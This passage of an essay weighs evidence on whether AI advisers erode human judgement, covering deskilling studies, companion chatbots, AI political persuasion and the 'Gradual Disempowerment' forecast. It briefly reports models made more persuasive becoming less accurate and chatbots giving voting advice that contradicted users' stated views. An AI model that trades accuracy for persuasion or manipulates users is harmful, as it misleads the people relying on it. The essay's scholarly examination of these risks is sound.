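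This objection works well against a guardian that only soothes, but less well against one that gives advice, because restless people have more to ask about. Someone who is afraid of falling behind wants to know whether to change jobs, and careers were the second most common subject on which people sought Claude's guidance. Tocqueville's Americans were also too busy with private business to spend much time on public affairs, so their restlessness could make them more dependent even while they felt as energetic as ever.

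Boredom doesn't always free people from dependence, either. Some of the most dependent users in Sharma and colleagues' study kept coming back after saying that they meant to act on their own. These were extreme cases, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether ordinary users gradually stop asking for advice after a year or two. A study that followed the same people over time could test this. If the objection is right, they should ask for less advice the longer they have had an adviser.

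## Do people lose abilities when AI thinks for them?

People who practise a task with AI often do worse at it afterwards than people who practised alone. Researchers have found this in school mathematics, arithmetic, reading and programming. It is less clear whether AI weakens abilities that people already have, because the two main studies of experienced doctors had conflicting results. These experiments also used tasks with right answers, whereas Tocqueville worried about people's judgement in running their own lives.

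Writers on deskilling sometimes confuse three effects. A person may lose an ability she had, or never acquire one because AI did the work she would have learned from. Either would count as the decline Tocqueville predicted. She may also misjudge how able she is. This matters for his prediction that people will stay content, because someone who knew what she had lost would have a reason to complain.

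### Students and programmers

McCord's figures on students come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. They assigned about fifty classes to three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The groups differed only in what students could use during practice. The control group had notes and a textbook. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints without the answer. Those instructions also contained the correct solutions and common student mistakes.

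The control group averaged 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised this by about 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam, the control group averaged 32%, and students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower. This is the 17% fall that McCord quotes, which sounds larger than 5.4 points because everyone's marks were low. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as the control group, despite their much higher practice scores, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't raise exam marks.

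The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" The researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have misled the students. But students who had used it did not do clearly worse on exam problems when it had often got the reasoning wrong on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used it as a crutch and skipped the thinking. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which fits the GPT Tutor result better than the original title did.

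The Turkish students who used GPT Base learned less in a session than classmates who worked without AI, but they didn't lose any mathematics they already knew. They took the exam straight after the session, so the result doesn't show how a year with GPT Base would have affected them.

Anthropic's trial with programmers found a similar failure to learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior in its summary, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

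The AI group scored 4.15 marks lower on the 27-mark quiz, which is about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The 17% difference in the Turkish study is much smaller because it is a share of the control group's low average. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 people who worked without AI. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think taught them more.

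Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
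| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions. The top and bottom rows are still interesting to compare because both groups let AI write their code, but only one went on to ask how it worked. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people who don't have to write detailed questions skip the thinking that goes into them.

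They also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to do so used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. These online workers had an obvious reason to finish quickly, but so do many people who use AI at work.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell from a person's work whether she has learned anything. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that a programmer who uses AI to replace practice can produce the same code as one who uses it to get more out of practice. Yao looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of competitive programmers, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. Among newer competitors who reached a major university contest that bans AI, those whose records had shifted further towards this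 pattern tended to do better.

This doesn't mean AI made them better. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds probably kept out people who had let AI replace their practice, so the contest included mainly people who had learned from AI. The pattern is also ambiguous, since a programmer who had simply improved would also solve more problems on the first attempt.

### Ten minutes of arithmetic

Most adults have already learned fractions, so an experiment with fractions comes closer to testing whether people lose an ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, and a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone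 tried three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed people in the control group who couldn't do fractions, but not people in the AI group who couldn't do them and had copied the answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test that everyone took beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% correct for the AI group against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. A third experiment, which used reading questions like those on American college admissions tests, found larger gaps. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly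 and skipped 1%.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups' scores had been similar before the experiment, but Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to ask for hints. Participants weren't penalized for wrong answers or rewarded for right ones, so someone who just wanted to finish had a reason both to ask for answers and to skip problems later.

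The AI users also probably didn't lose much ability in ten minutes. By the time of the test, the control group had worked through about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so some of the gap probably comes from what the control group learned. A third group that spent those ten minutes on something unrelated would help settle this, because if AI use itself does harm, the AI group should do worse than that group too.

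The skipping is closer to Tocqueville's worry than the wrong answers are, because he expected people to stop trying as well as to become less able. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might have this effect. People who get answers in seconds may start to find ordinary effort hard, and so be more likely to ask for help next time. People who never struggle through a problem alone also don't find out what they can do. Both ideas support the ratchet in McCord's argument, but the experiments didn't test either of them. The experiments show that some people gave up more easily in the few minutes after losing the assistant, and some of them may just have been annoyed.

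### Doctors who already had the skill

The evidence on experienced workers comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

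Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4%. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, some patients went home with adenomas that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

But the study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, and Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss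 of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also lower than before the clinics had AI. The difference could be due to chance, but it would be expected if something other than a loss of unaided skill was lowering detection. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

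A Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones, but the changes within each row can be.

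| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last stages for either Norwegian group. Their estimate for experienced doctors makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors seemed to keep part of their improvement, but this apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last stage, which raised the average. The group had also gained well over a year of ordinary experience by then.

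Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may be temporary. They mention an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. A doctor used to having AI point out growths might search less actively on a day without it, more from a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and return to her old habits once AI was gone for good.

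This is only partly reassuring to someone worried about a permanent guardian. People who could recover their judgement after a few months without AI wouldn't be in perpetual childhood. But Tocqueville's guardian never leaves, and most people keep their phones with them, so the Polish doctors' situation is more like daily life with an AI adviser. They had AI for about half of their examinations, and in the rest they found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it.

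*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish study. Doctors who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but it included only six endoscopists.

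### Do people notice?

In the Turkish experiment, students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group, but they didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had done about the same. Both groups had just solved more practice problems than the control group, and they seem to have taken this as a sign of how much they had learned.

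The programmers in Anthropic's trial were better judges of their own learning. Those who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they were right. Perhaps programmers can tell when they have pasted in code they don't understand. Both groups also said they had enjoyed the tasks, so noticing the difference didn't make the AI users unhappy with how they had worked.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to estimate how well they had done on problems they solved with AI. In the first study, 246 Americans tried 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they solved 13 and thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged about 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped.

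The participants' other guesses suggest that the mistake came more from overrating ChatGPT than from overrating themselves. They thought ChatGPT would have solved nearly 18 problems by itself, when it averaged fewer than 14. They overrated themselves by about half as much, guessing that they would have solved 11.6 without it, about two more than the earlier sample had managed. Newer models are much better at such problems. If ChatGPT had solved 18 out of 20, the participants' estimate of the joint result would have been much more accurate, but they would have been no better at judging what they could do alone.

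McCord cites this study to argue that the people who use AI most are the most wrong about what it does to their "independent capacity". The study doesn't support that, because it didn't test what people could do after using AI, and it measured their knowledge of AI rather than how much they used it. People with more technical knowledge did overestimate their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about it. The other two kinds of AI knowledge they measured had no reliable link to the size of the error. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

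Fernandes and colleagues repeated the study with 452 people, paid them for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. The results were similar. People who are paid to be accurate have less reason to flatter themselves, so vanity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

McCord also cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced software developers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI. McCord writes that the developers believed they were 24% faster, but this was their forecast before they started. After finishing, they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is still a striking mistake. But the study measured how long tasks took with and without AI, not whether the developers had become worse at programming. It is also weak evidence about today's AI, which is far better at programming than the tools of early 2025.

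These studies support the prediction that people can be content with help that teaches them less than they think. The error isn't specific to AI. A student can think she understands a clear lecture until she tries the problems. Bastani and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same mismatch between how much people learn and how much they think they have learned.

### When AI helps people learn

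Some students learn more with AI. In one proctored experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain remained a week later, when they also wrote better essays unaided. Writing improved more among students who had asked AI to explain ideas than among those who had asked it to produce text. AI may have helped because students who used it spent less of their time drafting and had more left for other parts of the work.

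This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that using AI weakens the mind. It fits the other experiments fairly well if the effect depends on which part of the work AI takes over. The Turkish students were supposed to practice solving problems, and GPT Base could do that for them. For the undergraduates, typing out a draft may have been the part of the work they could most easily skip. Similarly, the judge in Tocqueville's civil trials left the verdict to the jurors.

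AI can also be set up to leave the learner more to do. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a tutor instructed to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. It did better than GPT Tutor, which only prevented harm. But the Harvard and Turkish students differed in age, subject and much else, so the instructions may not explain the better result.

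If judgement fades gradually through disuse, studies of longer AI use should find worse effects. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer use, which is weak evidence against gradual decline. But university courses are short compared with the decade of delegation that McCord imagines, and students are still trying to learn, whereas someone who asks an adviser which insurance to buy usually just wants the insurance.

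### From fractions to how to live

People have handed parts of their thinking to machines before. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still has to work out what to calculate. Satellite navigation also chooses the route, and a driver who always follows it may never learn her way around her own city, though she still decides where to go. An AI adviser can help with that decision too, which makes it harder to compare to a calculator.

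Whether a lost skill matters also depends on what else it supports and on what happens when the machine fails. Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions to learn algebra, however good their calculators are. Pilots must be able to fly when the autopilot stops working. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator has advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they keep their skills. A regulator can give that advice because it knows which skill it wants to preserve and can test whether a pilot still has it.

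Judgement about how to live is much harder to test than arithmetic, because a question like whether to move closer to one's parents has no right answer. If someone asks an AI adviser and then moves, the move doesn't show whether she has become better or worse at such decisions. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did involve a personal choice, but it measured how much people gave, not whether they had become worse at deciding.

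It is unclear whether the results on fractions and colonoscopies carry over to such decisions. Mill compared the mind to a muscle, but being out of practice at one kind of problem may not affect others, since a person can be excellent at mathematics and hopeless with money. Everyday life also provides practice that AI can't easily remove. A woman who takes a job on an adviser's recommendation still has to get along with her colleagues and find out whether she likes the work. She may learn a good deal about what she wants by doing the job, even though she had little part in choosing it.

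On the other hand, decisions about how to live give people much slower feedback than school exercises do. The Turkish students took an exam within the hour and still didn't realise they had learned less. Someone who chooses a career with AI may wait years to find out how it went, and she will never see how the alternative would have turned out. If her judgement got worse, she would have few chances to notice, and she would have made too few such decisions for an occasional bad one to stand out.

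Researchers could test how well people make some everyday decisions by using ones with clearly bad options. They could give half of a large group an AI adviser for household matters for a year, then ask everyone to choose, without help, from a list of insurance plans in which some cost more and cover less. They could also record how many people asked for the adviser back before looking at the list. The experiment would follow adults long enough to detect a gradual decline in the small practical matters where Tocqueville expected it to begin, though it wouldn't measure wisdom.

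## What does reliance on AI do to citizens?

People who use AI for company tend to be lonelier and to spend less time with others, but in trials lasting a few weeks, chatbots have had little effect on people's social lives. A chatbot told to argue for a candidate can sway some voters, and people who ask a chatbot their own questions can end up better informed. Tocqueville predicted that people would no longer start things together and would choose worse leaders, but there is less evidence about these two changes than about the other effects.

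### Friends and chatbots

In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup warned that this correlation does not show whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship in the survey differed from the others mainly in having no trusted adult outside the family.

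The friendship figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the people Tocqueville described also had friends. A student with four close friends who has never been to a public meeting fits his account of individualism well. Loneliness matters to his argument because people who seldom meet are less likely to discover problems they could solve together.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and they are only correlations, since the survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same moment. Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly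 predict well-being a year later.

The other study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did more to separate cause from effect. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries and found that people who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use also predicted more isolation later when measured by a single survey question, but it did not predict a loss of connection on a broader and more stable scale. These results, too, are correlations, and they come from exploratory analyses.

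Randomised trials can show what chatbot use causes, though only over a few weeks. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. After 21 days they found no significant difference in the two groups' social health or relationships. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from a randomised trial. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have fared without one.

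*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial, in which 2,028 adults talked to one version or another of an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warmer, with more relationship-seeking behaviour, and others colder. The warmer versions left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also made people keener to seek AI companionship in future, but had no discernible effect on loneliness or social connection.

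Participants tired of the warm versions. At first they found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. This partly supports the contest essay's prediction that people would get bored with AI companions. But 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. In the trial's opening survey, 33% said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so daily.

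UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners and put students in a better mood.

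*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an earlier paper (2024), found that people felt less lonely straight after talking to a chatbot than just before. Both results could be right if the relief is brief. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC trial, thinks Sam failed because its users had no chance to give anything back. Tocqueville would have agreed, since he thought people develop their feelings and minds only by influencing each other. The trial didn't test Li's explanation, however. First-year students have plenty of people around them, so a chatbot might do more for someone housebound.

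The trial suggests a harm that users wouldn't notice. A student who chats with Sam feels better and is no lonelier than before. But if she would otherwise have texted a classmate, she has missed a benefit and possibly the chance to make a friend.

### Asking AI instead of each other

Some evidence on joint action comes from settings where people used to help each other and now ask AI. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students said they increasingly took their questions to AI instead of classmates. Classmates who were asked for help often passed on ChatGPT's answer or told the person to ask ChatGPT themselves. This also left students who didn't use AI with fewer people to turn to. The study relies on students' memories and didn't measure how much they had helped each other before.

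Programmers left a better record because for years they posted questions on Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answered them and anyone could read the answers. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites where ChatGPT was harder to access or less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

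*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) explains why the loss could spread. When AI answers a question privately, nobody else checks the answer or can find it later in an archive. Experienced members also have less reason to visit when fewer questions are posted. This resembles Tocqueville's circle of associations. But the paper adds that AI can help beginners write answers they couldn't have managed before.

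Stack Overflow is a weak example of an association, though, because most of its members never meet. A volunteer who stops answering questions there may also spend the time at choir practice instead. Similarly, the welfare-state studies found that people did less of some kinds of voluntary work without giving up on associations in general. AI could also make associations easier to start. A tenant who wants to organise her building can have an assistant draft the leaflet, explain the housing rules and suggest an agenda. She would still have to persuade her neighbours to come, which is the part Tocqueville cared about. The fall in joint action is therefore plausible for exchanges of information, where most people only wanted an answer, but so far unsupported for groups that people join in order to act.

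### Can AI change votes?

Persuasion experiments show how much a chatbot can sway a voter who agrees to talk to it, but they don't directly test Tocqueville's prediction about political choice.

About two months before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points, perhaps because they had heard less about the candidates than Americans had.

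These shifts don't show that the voters judged badly. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using any. A voter who changes her mind after hearing a good reason is doing what Tocqueville hoped jurors would do. But the reasons have to be true, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

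*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both worked mostly by getting the model to include more information, and where they made it more persuasive they also made it less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. This counts somewhat against the fear that AI will control people by knowing each of them intimately, at least in politics.

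A voter who asks AI for advice may be easier to influence than one who is arguing with it, because she may not have a view yet. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority reported a test of four chatbots. It described invented voters whose opinions matched particular parties and asked the chatbots whom each should vote for. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first. Those two parties won 46 of the 150 seats, so voters as a whole weren't following the chatbots. But someone who did rely on one could have received advice that contradicted her stated opinions.

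Even a perfect voting recommendation would not test Tocqueville's prediction, because a voter who follows it might choose well this year and still be less able to choose by herself in ten years. To test the prediction, researchers would have to ask the same people over several elections to match parties to their own views without help, much as people in the mathematics and colonoscopy studies were tested after AI was taken away.

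### Do people come to think alike?

McCord worries that people who consult the same source will absorb the same consensus. This worry has some experimental support. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. They were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey also shifted toward it.

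The researchers had given that assistant its bias. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that ordinary models may share tendencies that nobody intended. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. A customer who switches companies may therefore get much the same answer, which weakens the protection that competition offers.

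Metaphors are very different from political opinions, however, and neither study followed a population to see whether its views converged. Convergence also isn't always a loss. If AI teaches people how their tax system works, their beliefs about it will become more alike because fewer of those beliefs are wrong. McCord's worry applies better to questions where reasonable people differ, or where the consensus might be mistaken. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues suggests that today's models often adapt to the user's existing view on such questions, which would tend to preserve differences.

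### Checking politicians and finding common ground

AI could also make citizens harder to fool. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that politicians make dubious claims partly because checking them takes time and expertise that few voters have. An AI agent could almost instantly compare a minister's statement with the evidence and with what she said last year. Politicians who expected this would have more reason to be careful. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who searched the internet in the usual way.

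This kind of help might let voters judge politicians' promises even if they have never run anything themselves. But the gain is no larger than what a search engine provides, and it depends on what the model's owner wants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that making models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and a user can't easily tell whether she is talking to such a model. Page accepts that the hopeful outcome requires that models serve each user and that companies have little central influence over what those models tell people.

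His example from Brazil has a safeguard that a private chat lacks, because the findings were public and anyone could dispute them. In 2016 a group of activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, searched the expenses of members of parliament for suspicious claims. Citizens formed an association and used AI to do work that would otherwise have required many clerks. They used it to watch the government, whereas Tocqueville feared that people would ask the government to watch the public houses for them.

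AI can also help people who disagree find common ground. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024) describes a system that Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built to mediate within small groups in Britain. Each person wrote an opinion on a policy question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised the winner. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and ended up less divided than they began. The human mediators were not professionals, so a skilled mediator might have done better.

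Tocqueville would probably have had mixed feelings about this. Members had to use judgement to rank drafts and explain what was wrong with them, and the procedure gave them time to think. But they didn't talk to each other, and the system did the hardest part, finding words that an opponent can accept. A town meeting trains people because they have to do that themselves. Groups that use such a system might reach better agreements without getting any better at reaching them on their own.

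A lighter form of help avoids this problem by leaving people to make their own arguments and persuade each other. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, from 2023, Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control. As the pairs chatted online, AI offered some participants politer or more understanding versions of their messages, which they could use, edit or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations as better, and the suggestions didn't change participants' views on gun policy.

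### Citizens nobody needs

Tocqueville described citizens under the tutelary power as a hard-working flock, and he assumed that their guardian would always have a use for them. A.E. Snow questions that assumption in a contest essay for the Cosmos Institute, because AI could do the citizens' work. The market would then have as little need for capable people as the state does. Snow hopes that voluntary associations could develop people's abilities instead, as long as the state protects many different associations, stops any of them from absorbing the rest, and leaves them some privacy from its AI.

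In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a similar worry into a forecast about the economy, culture and the state. They argue that people keep these systems working in their favour in two ways. People vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also do the work and thinking that the systems need to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep them reasonably healthy, trained and willing. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI takes over the work, people lose that influence and some of the first kind too, since a strike by workers nobody needs costs an employer very little.

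No one has to plan this. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to a rival that uses AI to decide faster. The rival can then spend money on politics and public opinion to make the change easier. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages has little incentive to represent its citizens. In the milder version of this forecast, people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and economic growth hides the loss. In the worst version, people can't afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could die out.

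Page's account of East Germany shows how much even a police state has depended on people. The Stasi, its secret police, employed about 90,000 people and used roughly 190,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. Any of these employees and informants could have refused, warned a friend or written an uninformative report. AI could watch everyone without their cooperation. One of the obstacles Tocqueville described, an administration too crude to reach every household, also protected citizens because it meant that rulers needed many willing helpers.

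Pensioners are a difficult case for the forecast. Rich countries don't need the labour of most retired people, yet they spend heavily on them, largely because the old vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour isn't needed. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and that governments respect elections partly because they need those workers' cooperation. If so, the vote has never had to protect people without the backing of workers whom governments need, and nobody knows how well it would.

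Kuwait comes closer to not needing its citizens' taxes, since oil pays for most of its government. It gives citizens public jobs, free health care and subsidies, and in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament. Kuwaitis have lost political influence but are still cared for, which looks more like Tocqueville's tutelary power than like abandonment. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. So a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them, and may still answer to them if its institutions were strong beforehand.

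### How to tell the forecasts apart

In Tocqueville's account, citizens lose their influence because they have stopped using their judgement. In the rival forecast, they could lose their influence even if they were as capable as ever. The table shows what an observer would expect to see in each case.

| What to watch | Tocqueville's guardian | Unneeded citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Judgement declines first, then influence. | Influence declines even where judgement hasn't. |
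| Care | It continues, in more and more detail. | It shrinks, or lasts only as long as goodwill does. |
| Strikes and boycotts | It seldom occurs to people to organise one. | People organise them, and nobody gives way. |
| More practice in self-government | People regain influence as they regain ability. | People become more able but no more powerful. |

A fall in people's skills would not by itself show that relying on AI had caused it. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and individuals to stop investing in abilities that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. Someone who never learns to draft a contract because she relies on an AI assistant would score as low on a test as someone who never learns because no firm will train her, so a researcher would have to find out why each of them hadn't learned.

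Income is easier to track than judgement. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American national income going to workers has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so by that measure the economy still depends on people. If people's judgement declined while that share held steady, it would support Tocqueville. If the share collapsed while people could still run a meeting, weigh evidence and vote sensibly, the rival forecast would explain more. Growth in clubs and congregations while paid work was disappearing would support Snow's hope for voluntary associations.

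## Is the guidance wrong if people choose it and benefit?

Many complaints about AI advisers concern bad advice, hidden motives or pressure. Suppose none of these applies, and the advice is good, people welcome it, and they can leave whenever they like. Tocqueville's guardian nearly meets the first two conditions, since it works for people's happiness and they are content with it. Three philosophical objections remain, from Kant, Mill and Tocqueville.

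### Kant's comfortable minors

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), defined enlightenment as a person's emergence from "self-imposed nonage". Nonage (also translated as "minority" or "immaturity") is the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. It is self-imposed when a person has enough understanding but lacks the courage to use it. "It is so comfortable to be a minor," Kant wrote. He imagined having a book to think for him, a pastor to act as his conscience and a physician to prescribe his diet, and said he would then have no need to think, "if only I can pay".

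Kant's guardians have much in common with the one Tocqueville described 56 years later. They treat their wards as "domestic cattle" and never let them take a step without leading-strings. But they also frighten the wards with the dangers of walking alone, whereas Tocqueville's guardian makes walking unnecessary. A polite AI adviser frightens nobody, so only Kant's point about comfort applies to it. His argument then runs:

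1. An adult who can use her own understanding is responsible for using it.
2. If she lets someone else's judgement replace hers because that is easier, she is not using it.
3. So she fails in a responsibility, even if the guidance is good.

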